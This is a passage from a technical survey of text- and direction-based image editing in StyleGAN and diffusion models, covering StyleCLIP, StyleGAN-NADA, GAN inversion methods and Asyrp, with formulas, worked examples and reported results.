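To find the style channel for grey hair, Wu and colleagues needed pictures of grey-haired people. Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *StyleCLIP*, replaced the pictures with the words "grey hair" and used CLIP to judge how well an edited face fits them. They developed three methods for StyleGAN2 and timed them on a single consumer graphics card:

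| Method | What it computes | Preparation | Time per edit | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent optimization | a new code for one image and one prompt | none | 98 seconds | W+ |
| Latent mapper | a separate step for each image, for one prompt | 10–12 hours per prompt | 75 milliseconds | W+ |
| Global direction | one direction per prompt, the same for all images | 4 hours per generator | 72 milliseconds | S |

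None of the three methods uses labels, but only latent optimization and the global direction are zero-shot. Latent optimization trains no network, although it has to repeat its search for every image. The global direction needs four hours of preparation, but only once per generator, and the result works for every later prompt. The mapper isn't zero-shot because it needs hours of training for each new prompt.

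### Optimizing one image at a time

Latent optimization starts from the code w_s of the original image and looks for a code w that fits the prompt t better:

$$\min_{w \in W+} \; D_{\text{CLIP}}(G(w), t) + \lambda_{L2}\,\|w - w_s\|_2 + \lambda_{ID}\, L_{ID}(w)$$

D_CLIP is 1 minus the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the prompt. The middle term keeps the new code close to the old one. L_ID is the change in identity, measured with a face-recognition network as in InterFaceGAN's tests. Without the last two terms, a different person's face would satisfy the prompt "blond hair" as long as it had blond hair.

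Gradient descent adjusts w over 200–300 steps, while the generator and CLIP stay fixed. The weights λ depend on the edit. For example, the prompt "Beyonce" is meant to change the person's identity, so it needs a lower λ_ID. Patashnik and colleagues found the results so sensitive to these settings that they left latent optimization out of their comparisons.

### A mapper for each prompt

The mapper is a network M_t trained to make the edit for one prompt t. It takes a face's code w and outputs a step, so the edited code is w + M_t(w). Training minimises the same three terms over many faces, with the length of the step as the distance term. The mapper has three smaller networks, one each for StyleGAN's coarse, medium and fine layers. For hairstyle edits, leaving out the fine network helps preserve the picture's colours.

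In practice, the mapper takes similar steps for different faces, although it could take a completely different step for each one. Patashnik and colleagues ran mappers for eight prompts on the CelebA-HQ test faces and compared the steps in pairs. The mean cosine similarity ranged from 0.73 for "purple hair" to 0.84 for "afro" and "curly". Unrelated directions in a space with 9,216 dimensions would have a cosine close to zero.

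These figures also indicate how well a single direction could replace the individual steps. Let d₁, …, d_n be the steps rescaled to length 1, let c be their mean pairwise cosine, and let d̄ be their average. For large n, ‖d̄‖² is approximately c, so the mean cosine between a step and the average direction is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{d_i \cdot \bar{d}}{\|\bar{d}\|} = \|\bar{d}\| \approx \sqrt{c}$$

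The similarity is 0.85 for "purple hair" and 0.92 for "afro". A global direction should therefore work reasonably well for most faces, at least for these prompts, five of which concern hair. Part of the similarity may come from the mapper itself, since a small network with a penalty on long steps tends to learn one step that suits all faces.

The remaining differences can still matter. Pairwise cosines of 0.73 to 0.84 correspond to angles of 33 to 43 degrees. The largest angles between StyleFlow's edits are about the same size, and adapting the direction to each face clearly helped there.

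### Deriving a global direction from text

Patashnik and colleagues compute the global direction, which lies in S, in four steps:

1. Write down the target, such as "a sports car", and a neutral description, such as "a car". Put each into a bank of 80 sentence templates ("a cropped photo of the …"), average CLIP's embeddings for each description, subtract the neutral average from the target average, and rescale the difference to length 1. The result is the text direction Δt.
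2. For each style channel c, generate 100 pairs of images. In each pair, one image has the channel raised by five standard deviations and the other has it lowered by five. The difference between their CLIP embeddings is Δi_c.
3. Compute the channel's relevance to the text:

$$R_c = \mathbb{E}[\Delta i_c \cdot \Delta t]$$

4. Set entry c of the editing direction Δs to R_c if |R_c| is at least a threshold β, and to zero otherwise. Edit an image with s + αΔs.

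The expectation in step 3 equals E[Δi_c] · Δt. The average effect of each channel, E[Δi_c], doesn't depend on the prompt, so the program can store it once per generator. A new prompt then requires only one dot product per channel.

To see what β does, suppose that three channels have the following relevances to "grey hair": 0.3 for hair colour, 0.2 for wrinkles and 0.1 for eyeglasses. If their effects simply add up, an edit shifts the image along Δt in proportion to the sum of R_c² over the channels it uses:

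| Threshold β | Channels that change | Shift along Δt | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | hair colour, wrinkles, eyeglasses | 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 | 100% |
| 0.15 | hair colour, wrinkles | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 | 93% |
| 0.25 | hair colour | 0.09 | 64% |

Raising β gives a cleaner but weaker edit. Recovering the full shift with hair colour alone requires multiplying α by 0.14/0.09, or about 1.6, which makes the hair even greyer.

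Patashnik and colleagues show the same pattern on real faces. A high threshold turns only the hair grey, while a lower one also adds wrinkles and changes the face's shape. They recommend lower thresholds for attributes such as age, which fits Wu and colleagues' failure to find a single channel for "young". In an interactive demonstration, they initially set β so that 20 channels changed for faces and 100 for cars.

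The threshold β can remove only the channels with lower CLIP relevance scores. If the wrinkle channel in the example had a relevance of 0.4, no value of β would grey the hair without adding wrinkles.

### How the edits compare

The best StyleCLIP method depends on the prompt. For "Trump", the mapper captured Trump's identity, while the global direction produced only general features such as blond hair and squinting eyes. Both methods produced a satisfactory mohawk. For "without wrinkles", the global direction removed the wrinkles and left most of the face unchanged, while the mapper failed. Patashnik and colleagues attribute the mapper's failure to its use of W+, which is more entangled than S.

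StyleCLIP also compared its global direction with GANSpace, InterFaceGAN and StyleSpace on Wu and colleagues' three attributes (gender, grey hair and lipstick), matching the edit strengths in the same way. GANSpace's edits also changed skin colour and lighting, and InterFaceGAN's lipstick edit sometimes changed the person's identity. StyleCLIP's edits looked very similar to StyleSpace's and changed little besides the target attribute.

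This comparison consists of example pictures, without Attribute Dependency scores. The similarity to StyleSpace is also unsurprising, because both methods edit in S and each of the three attributes has a known channel there, so CLIP was needed only to find it. The real advantage over StyleSpace is that an editor can request an edit such as a mohawk in text, without collecting example pictures.

*HyperGAN-CLIP* (Anees, Baykal and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test on CelebA photographs, in which each method had to add attributes that the faces lacked. StyleCLIP's global directions were 33.1% accurate for single attributes and 11.4% for several at once. Latent optimization reached 15.9% and 3.4%. CLIPInverter, a later GAN method that trains on text descriptions, reached 61.4% and 41.7%.

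Some of StyleCLIP's failures may come from the settings, since the best edit strength (α) can differ between prompts. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *DeltaEdit*, found that the global direction gave the best result at α = 1 for "big eyes" and at α = 4 for "black clothes".

### The directional CLIP loss

StyleCLIP changes only the latent code and leaves the generator as it is. *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) instead retrains the generator, so that a model of dogs can produce cats without training on any pictures of cats.

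Minimising D_CLIP doesn't work for training the generator. In latent optimization, the fixed generator keeps the images realistic, but a generator in training can learn to add tiny pixel patterns that raise CLIP's score for "cat" without producing a cat. It can also produce the same high-scoring cat for every latent code, because the loss doesn't reward variety.

Gal and colleagues took their solution from StyleCLIP's global direction. They keep a frozen copy of the original generator and compare the two generators' images for the same code w:

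$$\Delta T = E_T(\text{target text}) - E_T(\text{source text})$$

$$\Delta I = E_I(G_{\text{train}}(w)) - E_I(G_{\text{frozen}}(w))$$

$$L_{\text{direction}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}$$

Here E_T and E_I are CLIP's text and image encoders. The loss is zero when the image embedding changes in the same direction as the text embedding, for instance from "dog" to "cat".

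A two-dimensional example shows why this discourages turning different dogs into the same cat. Let the text direction be (1, 0), and let two dogs lie at (0, 0) and (0, 1). If both become the same cat at (1, 0.5), the changes are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). Each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the text direction, so the loss is 0.11. If they become different cats at (1, 0) and (1, 1), both changes are (1, 0) and the loss is zero.

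Style changes, such as turning photographs into sketches, took a few minutes of training or less. Shape changes were harder. After being trained to turn dogs into cats, the generator produced cats, dogs and animals in between, so Gal and colleagues added a StyleCLIP mapper to steer all latent codes towards the cats. The whole process took about six hours.

Editing directions from the original generator still worked after retraining. For example, InterFaceGAN's age direction also aged the faces in the new style. DiffusionCLIP later applied text-driven CLIP guidance to diffusion models.

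### Are text and image differences parallel?

StyleCLIP's global direction and the directional loss both use a difference between texts in place of a difference between images. Patashnik and colleagues expected these two differences to be roughly parallel in "well trained areas" of CLIP's space but did not measure this.

CLIP's training doesn't bring the embeddings of matching images and texts fully together. *Mind the Gap* (2022) found that image and text embeddings lie in completely separate regions. This modality gap already exists when the networks have random weights, and the paper concludes that contrastive training, which teaches the model to tell true pairs from false ones, preserves it. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap still appears when the experimenters remove such starting conditions, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *On the modality gap and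 the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) says recent findings describe the gap as an inherent feature of contrastive models.

A gap need not affect differences. If every text embedding equalled the matching image embedding plus the same vector g, then g would cancel:

$$(i_2 + g) - (i_1 + g) = i_2 - i_1$$

The difficulty arises when the offset varies from one concept to another, and CLIP's training objective doesn't directly prevent that.

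Lyu and colleagues argued that differences between CLIP embeddings align well across images and text, even though the embeddings themselves do not. Their evidence was a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of face data, in which the differences overlapped much more than the original embeddings. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together and doesn't preserve angles.

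Their method, DeltaEdit, is a more practical test. They trained a network to predict the change in style values from the difference between two images' CLIP embeddings, then gave it differences between text embeddings instead. Although the network was trained without text, it produced recognisable edits for 21 face attributes, which would hardly be possible if the two kinds of difference were unrelated. However, DeltaEdit had the lowest accuracy in Anees and colleagues' comparison, at 8.9% for single attributes. A follow-up, *DeltaSpace* (2023), repeats the claim of alignment but introduces a new feature space that is better aligned than CLIP's.

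Liu, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2025), in *AIR*, measured the angles directly. They took pairs of classes from six image collections, averaged the image embeddings within each class, and calculated misalignment as 1 minus the cosine between the image difference and the text difference. In all eight models they tested, including several versions of CLIP, misalignment tended to increase with the distance between the two classes. It was 0.285 (an angle of 44 degrees) from a Scottish terrier to a Bernese mountain dog, and 0.576 (65 degrees) from a grey wolf to the same dog.

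They also checked the text directions that StyleGAN-NADA uses against real images of the target:

| Change | Misalignment | Angle | Misalignment with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to baby | 0.68 | 71° | 0.49 |
| Dog to cat | 0.54 | 63° | 0.26 |

For the change from human to baby, the text and image directions have a cosine of 0.32. Two random directions in CLIP's 512 dimensions would be almost exactly at right angles, so the text carries information about the visual change. But only about 10% of the text direction's squared length lies along the image direction, so "roughly parallel" overstates the alignment, even for this change within human faces.

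Liu and colleagues' remedy, AIR, periodically takes the partly changed images as a new starting point, learns a description for them, and recomputes the text direction from there to the target. The remaining distance is shorter, so the text guides the change better. For dog-to-cat changes, AIR improved FID against real cats from 70.87 to 56.20.

StyleCLIP can work despite these large angles because the relevance R_c is a dot product. Any part of Δt at right angles to every channel's effect contributes nothing to the edit, so much of the error may have no influence. Error that matches a channel's effect still changes the edit. StyleGAN-NADA is probably more sensitive to errors in Δt, since it can change the generator's weights to follow parts of the text direction that no style channel could reproduce.

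### Where text-driven edits fail

Patashnik and colleagues warn that an edit may not match the prompt if the prompt falls in a part of CLIP's space with few images. Ambiguous words can also produce unintended edits. When Gal and colleagues used the prompt "doctor", the resulting faces resembled David Tennant, an actor who starred in *Doctor Who*.

The generator also limits what StyleCLIP can do. StyleCLIP cannot make a generator of dogs produce cats, and in Gal and colleagues' tests none of its three methods could give dogs the features of celebrities. The global direction also often failed to turn tigers into wolves, even though the generator's training set included wolves and the same method easily turned tigers into lions. Patashnik and colleagues attribute this to the greater change in shape. Another possible reason, suggested by Liu and colleagues' results, is that the text direction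 becomes less accurate as the animals become less alike.

CLIP can also bring in attributes that the prompt doesn't mention. When Lyu and colleagues used a fixed threshold, the prompt "blue suit" also produced blue eyes, earrings and a slightly open mouth. In StyleGAN-NADA, "doctor" turned most faces male and "nurse" turned them female. Gal and colleagues reduced this bias by replacing the text with a few pictures of doctors and nurses of both sexes, though the generator could then pick up the hair colour or expressions in those pictures.

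### Suppressing the side effects

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Predict, Prevent, and Evaluate*, tried to identify the unwanted attributes in advance. Their method, PPE, modifies StyleCLIP's mapper in three stages:

1. Predict. Take up to 100 training photographs that best match the prompt according to CLIP, and find the ten other attributes that are most characteristic of them. For "grey hair", these include grey eyes and white skin.
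2. Prevent. Train the mapper with an extra penalty on changes in those ten attributes:

$$L_E = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{n=1}^{10}\big(D_{\text{CLIP}}(I, t_n) - D_{\text{CLIP}}(I', t_n)\big)^2$$

where I and I' are the images before and after the edit and t_n is the name of attribute n.

3. Evaluate. Divide the average change in the ten attributes by the change in the intended one, after putting all the changes on comparable scales.

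The penalty reduced the side effects, but it also weakened the edits:

| Prompt | Intended change, StyleCLIP | Intended change, PPE | Side-effect ratio, StyleCLIP | Side-effect ratio, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Arched eyebrows | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Blue eyes | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The ratios fell by about half or more, so PPE does more than weaken the edit. Xu and colleagues show pictures in which a higher edit strength restores the intended change while the rest of the face stays much the same. For earrings, however, the intended change fell from 0.46 to 0.07, and a higher edit strength probably could not make up for so large a drop. PPE also protects only the attributes it predicts. CLIP supplies both the training signal and the scores, so the evaluation is partly circular.

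*Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies edits that contradict the training photographs, such as purple eyebrows or green lipstick. StyleCLIP's mapper tended to colour the background or clothes, because green anywhere in the picture can slightly improve its match with "green lipstick". Edits made with the directional loss changed the image too much. This loss depends only on the angle between the image and text differences, so a change ten times as large in the same direction has the same loss.

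CF-CLIP rewards changes that point along the text direction and from the original image towards the target text, and penalises changes that point towards neutral descriptions such as "face". CLIP also scores the edited picture from random perspectives, which makes it harder for meaningless pixel patterns to raise the score. In a user study, 30 volunteers ranked four methods on face edits, with 1 as the best rank. CF-CLIP's average rank for accuracy was 1.69, compared with 2.35 for StyleGAN-NADA and 2.73 for StyleCLIP's mapper. It also ranked best for realism. But like PPE, it trains a new mapper for every prompt, so neither method is zero-shot.

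## What limits GAN edits: training data and the fitting of real photographs

A direction that works on generated images can still fail when an editor follows it too far or applies it to a real photograph. In *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) measured how far edits can go, using changes whose correct result is easy to compute, such as zooming, shifting and recolouring.

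### Learning to zoom, shift and recolour

Ordinary image software can enlarge any picture, so it can produce training examples without labels. For a zoom direction, Jahanian and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Sample a code z and generate the image G(z).
2. Enlarge the image with ordinary software by an amount that depends on α. The result is the target.
3. Generate G(z + αn) and compare it with the target, pixel by pixel.
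4. Adjust n to reduce the difference.

Over 20,000 codes, this minimises

$$n^* = \arg\min_n \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(z + \alpha n),\; \text{edit}(G(z), \alpha)\big)\big]$$

where the loss L is the squared difference. Most of the experiments used BigGAN, with one direction for all its classes. Shifting a picture leaves an empty strip at one edge, which the loss ignores, so the generator fills it in. When a daisy moved down, for example, sky appeared above it.

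The researchers also trained non-linear walks, in which a small network takes a short step that depends on the current latent code, and repeated steps give a larger change. Overall, the results were similar to those of linear walks. For zoom, the linear walk fell short of the requested amount but kept the pictures more realistic, with a smaller rise in FID.

They had a reason for using short steps of fixed size. Suppose instead that a network F chooses a direction for each code and the editor moves to z + αF(z). Two zooms of size α should equal one zoom of size 2α, so with z₁ = z + αF(z),

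$$z + 2\alpha F(z) = z_1 + \alpha F(z_1) \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(z_1) = F(z)$$

Jahanian and colleagues concluded that such a network learns to ignore z and gives every image the same direction. But the equation shows only that the direction stays the same along each path, so different images could still have different straight paths, like those that worked well in StyleFlow.

### How far the walks go

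To measure the edits, the researchers ran an object detector on the pictures before and after each walk. BigGAN usually centers the object, at 0.5 of the picture's width and height. The shift directions moved the most common position only as far as about 0.3 or 0.7. When the researchers requested vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels, FID rose sharply and the pictures became unrealistic.

Zooming also had diminishing effects, and FID rose when the zoom exceeded a factor of eight in either direction. A Persian cat eventually stopped growing, however large α became, and a pizza could not be rotated at all.

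The same direction also affected classes differently. One colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red. Another reddened jellyfish but hardly changed goldfinches. Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the training data caused these differences, because ImageNet's sports cars come in many colours and its fire engines are nearly all red.

They tested this on 100 classes. For each class k, they moved the images both ways along a direction and computed the difference between the two average results:

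$$\Delta\mu_k = \mu_k(+\alpha^*) - \mu_k(-\alpha^*)$$

They then compared this difference with the standard deviation of the same property in the class's training photographs. Laptops appear in ImageNet at many sizes, and zooming changed their size a lot. Robins vary little in size, and zooming changed them much less. The correlations across classes were all positive:

| Property changed | Linear walk | Non-linear walk |
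|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Horizontal position | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Vertical position | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Size (zoom) | 0.37 | 0.60 |

For linear walks, the squared correlation, which gives the share of variance accounted for, is 8% to 35%, so most of the difference between classes remains unexplained. Errors by the object detector may account for some of the unexplained part.

The generator's design also affects what an edit can do. Edits can sometimes produce things that don't occur naturally in the training photographs, such as the green faces that Jahanian and colleagues made with StyleGAN. In BigGAN, however, changing the colour or brightness could also change what the picture showed, for instance by turning an erupting volcano into a dormant one.

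### Changing the training data

Retraining a generator on more varied data is a more direct test of whether training data limits edits than a correlation across classes. Jahanian and colleagues did this with a small GAN for handwritten digits. They added zoomed, shifted and rotated copies of the digits to the training set (data augmentation), then learned the directions as before. The edits came closer to their targets, and the digits kept their shape further along each direction.

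The researchers also trained the generator and the direction together:

$$G^*, n^* = \arg\min_{G,\,n}\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}\big)$$

The first term rewards edits that match their targets, and the second rewards edited images that the discriminator can't distinguish from edited training images. Training with both terms pushes the generator toward a latent space in which zooming follows a straight line, and it reduced the error further.

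However, the remedy failed on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, where none of the training methods produced realistic edits and joint training did worst. The experiment is good evidence that the training data limits edits of digits, but it doesn't show how to overcome that limit in larger generators.

### Zooming in also moves the dog

Training data can also link two properties. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues found that BigGAN places small Labradors almost anywhere in the picture but usually puts large ones in the centre. Zooming in on a dog near the edge therefore tends to move it to the centre.

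Their remedy changes the shape of the walk. In a Gaussian latent space, all codes of the same length are equally likely, and a long straight step leads to lengths that sampling almost never produces. The researchers instead kept the length fixed and turned the code towards the zoom direction v along a great circle, the largest circle on the sphere of codes with that length:

$$z(\varphi) = \|z_0\|\,(u \cos\varphi + v \sin\varphi)$$

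Here u is the unit vector along the part of the original code z₀ perpendicular to v. As φ approaches 90 degrees, the cosine shrinks everything in the code except zoom, including the dog's position. To prevent this, they also tried a small circle, along which the code can change only in v and one other direction, chosen for having the weakest effect on the generator's first layer.

A code with three coordinates illustrates the difference:

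| Code | Zoom | Position | Weakest direction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After a straight step of 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7.1 |
| End of the great circle | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| End of the small circle | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The small circle preserves position and length but produces a weaker zoom. In measurements on Labradors, it shifted the dogs sideways by an average of 0.01 of the picture's width, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the other three walks. The enlarged dogs filled 0.76 of the picture, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the other walks. The researchers had picked classes in which size and position were strongly linked, so the benefit is probably smaller in a typical class.

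### Missing combinations and usable ranges

Some combinations of attributes rarely appear, no matter which edit is used. In StyleGAN2's face model, Härkönen and colleagues found a GANSpace direction that added wrinkles to adults but had no significant effect on children. Makeup directions worked on women's faces but had little or no effect on men's. When they combined a "masculine" slider with an "adult" slider, they could produce every combination except a masculine child.

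Other edits made unrequested changes. Making a car sportier put it on an open road, while making it more family-oriented put it in woods or city streets. Turning a dog often opened its mouth. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that these links come from car advertisements and dog portraits in the training data. They show these effects in example pictures and do not count how often they happen. Still, the examples are a reason for caution about global directions, since a researcher who tested the wrinkle slider only on adults would think it worked on everyone.

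The usable range also differs between sliders. The first ten or so components gave realistic pictures within about two standard deviations of the original. Component 37, which controls the roundness of the face when applied to layers 0–4, worked up to 20 standard deviations in either direction. Later components have smaller standard deviations, so the difference in actual step length is smaller than the difference in standard deviations. Still, a single limit in standard deviations would be too strict for some sliders.

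*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how long edits lose a person's identity. Its gender direction preserved identity fairly well only near the boundary between male and female. The distance nᵀz of a sampled code from a boundary follows a standard Gaussian distribution, so fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units away. As α grows, αn also outweighs the original code z, so different faces move towards the same extreme face.

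In StyleGAN, long edits worked better in W than in Z, where turning the head far enough also changed the skin colour. Even in W, identity changed more for some attributes than for others. On the face-recognition distance used earlier to compare layers, smiling scored 0.21, gender 0.40 and pose 0.46. The pose score may be too high, because face-recognition networks are less reliable at matching a person whose head is turned.

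### Fitting a real photograph

To edit a photograph, an editor must first find a code from which the generator reproduces it, a step called GAN inversion. Generated images do not need this step because their codes are already known.

One way is to optimize the code for that photograph alone. Starting from an initial code w, gradient descent reduces the difference between the photograph x and the generated image:

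$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \text{LPIPS}(x, G(w))$$

To edit a real photograph with a GAN, one first needs a latent code that reproduces it. Optimization finds this code by adjusting it to reduce the difference between the generated image and the photograph. This difference can be measured with LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed from a neural network's features. Another method is to train an encoder, a network that takes a photograph and outputs a code in a single pass. Shen and colleagues needed about three minutes per photograph for optimization and less than 0.1 seconds for an encoder, but optimization preserved the person's identity and facial details better.

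An exact match in W is usually impossible. A colour picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels contains about 3.1 million values, and W has only 512 dimensions to describe it. W+ and S have about 9,000 each, so they can come closer, but a better reconstruction can make the photograph harder to edit. Wu and colleagues optimized codes in all three spaces and compared the pictures:

| Space | Accuracy of the reconstruction | Naturalness of later edits |
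|---|---|---|
| W | worst | best |
| W+ | middle | middle |
| S | best | worst |

A generator with only two layers shows why this happens. Suppose each layer receives one number, and both always received the same number during training. The pair (1, 3) might reproduce a photograph exactly. An editor restricted to W must use a pair such as (2, 2), which gives a similar but different face. In W+, the editor can use (1, 3), but adding the edit (1, 1) gives (2, 4). The generator was never trained to produce realistic pictures from unequal pairs, and a direction that works on equal pairs may have a different effect on them.

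Wu and colleagues trained an encoder to output a code in S, then refined that code with 50 optimization steps instead of a few thousand. The image generated from the encoder's code resembled the photograph but had compression artefacts, which the short optimization removed. In their examples, later edits produced no visible artefacts. They believe that the encoder places the code near those of ordinary generated images, and that 50 steps are too few to move it far away.

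### Keeping the code close to W

Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, trained their encoder, e4e, to produce W+ codes close to W. A W+ code can be far from W because its layers have very different codes, or because the individual codes are unlike any that the mapping network produces. The training discourages both.

To keep the layers similar, e4e outputs one code w and an offset for each of the other layers:

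$$E(x) = (w,\; w + \Delta_1,\; \dots,\; w + \Delta_{N-1})$$

The training loss penalises the lengths of the offsets. For the first 20,000 training steps, all offsets are zero, so the encoder must represent each image with a single code. After that, training adds another offset every 2,000 steps. To keep each code plausible, a discriminator learns to tell the encoder's codes from real codes in W, and the encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator classifies as real.

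Tov and colleagues compared e4e with a baseline encoder that lacked these two constraints. On faces, e4e reduced the average spread between a code's layers from 325 to 20. Its reconstructions were less accurate, with an LPIPS of 0.23 instead of 0.17. But when 87 people judged which encoder's edited images were more realistic, they chose e4e in 86% of comparisons for faces, 82% for cars and 87% for horses.

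FID gave the opposite result for faces, at 81.08 after editing with e4e and 62.46 with the baseline. Tov and colleagues argue that FID also penalises inaccurate reconstruction. For example, an encoder that gave every man a realistic beard would get a worse FID, even though its pictures looked real. The user study is stronger evidence of realism, but participants judged only realism, so their answers don't show whether the edited person was still recognisable.

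The researchers also tested whether an edit could be undone. They inverted a photograph, edited its code, generated the new image and inverted that again. They then reversed the edit and measured how far the result was from the original code. The average distance on faces was 22 for e4e and 55 for the baseline. E4e's codes are much less spread out, which may explain part of this gap.

### Changing the generator to fit the photograph

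Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021), in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, avoided much of the compromise by changing the generator. Their method has two steps:

1. Optimize a code in W for the photograph. The result, called the pivot, gives a similar face that is easy to edit.
2. Hold the pivot fixed and adjust the generator's weights until the pivot produces the photograph itself.

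The second step adjusts the generator to minimise LPIPS plus the squared pixel difference. This could damage other faces, especially when one generator is fitted to several people. An optional penalty therefore discourages differences between the images that the old and new generators produce from other codes.

Roich and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ. In the table, identity is the similarity measured by a face-recognition network, where higher is better.

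| | Pivotal tuning | e4e | Optimization in W | Optimization in W+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS of the reconstruction | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Identity of the reconstruction | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Head rotation from the same edit | 14.9° | 14.6° | 15.0° | 11.2° |
| Identity after one edit | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Identity after a 10° rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
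| Time per photograph | under 3 minutes | under 1 second | about 1 minute | 4.5 minutes |

Pivotal tuning reconstructed photographs most accurately, and edits turned the head almost as far as they did for a code in W. It also reproduced face paint and hands, which the other methods did not. The same edit turned the head less in W+, which partly explains why identity held up so well there. With every head rotated by 10 degrees, pivotal tuning's lead over W+ in preserving identity shrank to 0.01. The evidence that pivotal tuning reconstructs photographs better is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it preserves identity better during a large edit.

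Pivotal tuning requires a separately tuned generator for each person, or a longer session that fits several people together. It does not change the editing directions. It can reproduce an unusual face, but there is little reason to expect it to produce combinations missing from the training data, such as wrinkles on a child.

Shen and colleagues tried to avoid inversion. They used InterFaceGAN to generate 10,000 pairs of faces before and after an edit, then trained a separate network to turn one into the other. The network works directly on photographs and preserved identity better than their encoder did. But each attribute needs its own network, and the method worked less well for smiles and couldn't learn to change head pose.

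### From GAN inversion to diffusion models

The difficulty of fitting photographs probably made diffusion models more attractive for editing them. A diffusion model's starting noise has as many values as the image it denoises, so inversion doesn't have to compress a photograph into 512 numbers. *Reversible Inversion for Training-Free Exemplar-guided Image Editing* (2025) describes a progression from GAN inversion to diffusion models and then to flow-based models, which follow nearly straight paths from noise to image. That history doesn't establish what caused the move, and the reasons are hard to separate because diffusion models also offered better pictures and control through text.

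The trade-off between speed, accuracy and editability evidently still mattered for GANs in 2025. *Advancing Facial Stylization through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision* (2025) describes W+ as more expressive but less editable than W, and encoders as faster but less precise than optimization. Its own system uses an encoder into W for speed. These comparisons summarize earlier work, so they don't rule out better inversion methods.

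Diffusion models have a similar problem. According to *Inverse-and-Edit* (2025), earlier fast inversion methods either lost fine detail and identity or let colours and structure drift. *SSI-DM* (2026) reports that adding too little noise to the photograph during its inversion leaves visible artefacts, while adding too much gives realistic pictures that no longer match the original.

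## Directions in the internal features of diffusion models

Inverting a photograph with a diffusion model gives a noise image the same size as the photograph, and adding a fixed vector to this noise is a poor way to edit the photograph. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) instead edited the U-Net's bottleneck activations, which form h-space. Most later searches for directions inside diffusion models build on their work.

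### Why the starting noise is a poor place for a direction

For a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, the starting noise x_T has 196,608 values. They have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so PCA cannot single out any direction, just as in BigGAN's Z. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) also notes that, unlike GAN latent spaces, this noise space is not low-dimensional. Kwon and colleagues note that adjusting x_T to fit a text prompt tends to distort the image or produce the wrong edit.

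Labeled examples help to find a direction in x_T, but it takes many of them. Haas and colleagues computed a "smile" direction by averaging the difference between smiling and unsmiling examples. A few examples were enough in h-space, but a similar result in x_T took more than 200.

The difference between two independent noise images with d values has a length of about √(2d), and nearly all of it is unrelated to smiling. Averaging over n pairs reduces this random part to √(2d/n), which is 627 for one pair and still 44 for 200 pairs. The bottleneck in Haas and colleagues' model has 32,768 values at each step, a sixth as many as the noise image, and these values mostly reflect the picture's content.

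### Shifting only the predicted image

A DDIM step has two parts:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\; P_t + D_t$$

P_t is the network's current estimate of the clean image, which the introduction to diffusion models wrote as x̂₀. D_t is the predicted noise multiplied by √(1 − a_{t−1}), and it points back towards the noisy image x_t. The same noise prediction enters both parts, with opposite signs. Adding Δε to it therefore changes the result by

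$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \left(-\frac{\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\sqrt{1-a_t}}{\sqrt{a_t}} + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

The table gives the two terms for a step that ends at one of two noise levels, starting from a_t = 0.5:

| a_{t−1} | Change through P_t | Change through D_t | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 (small step) | −0.711 Δε | +0.704 Δε | −0.007 Δε |
| 0.6 (large step) | −0.775 Δε | +0.632 Δε | −0.142 Δε |

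In the small step, 99% of the change cancels out. Kwon and colleagues avoid this by running the network twice at each step, once with the original bottleneck activations h_t and once with h_t + Δh_t. They use the shifted prediction in P_t and the original one in D_t, and call this the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp.

The bottleneck, which is the eighth layer of the U-Net and has no skip connection feeding directly into it, was chosen after the same kind of edit was tried at other layers. Edits at the first six layers produced hardly any visible change, and edits after the ninth produced severe artefacts. Edits at the seventh and ninth layers worked but were hard to tune.

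Asyrp finds the shift for a prompt such as "smiling face" as follows:

1. Take 1,000 images and run the denoising process on each in 40 steps.
2. At each step, let a small network compute a shift Δh_t from h_t and the step number.
3. Compare the predicted images P_t with and without the shift, using the directional CLIP loss and a penalty on the difference between their pixels.
4. Adjust the small network to reduce the loss. The diffusion model stays fixed.

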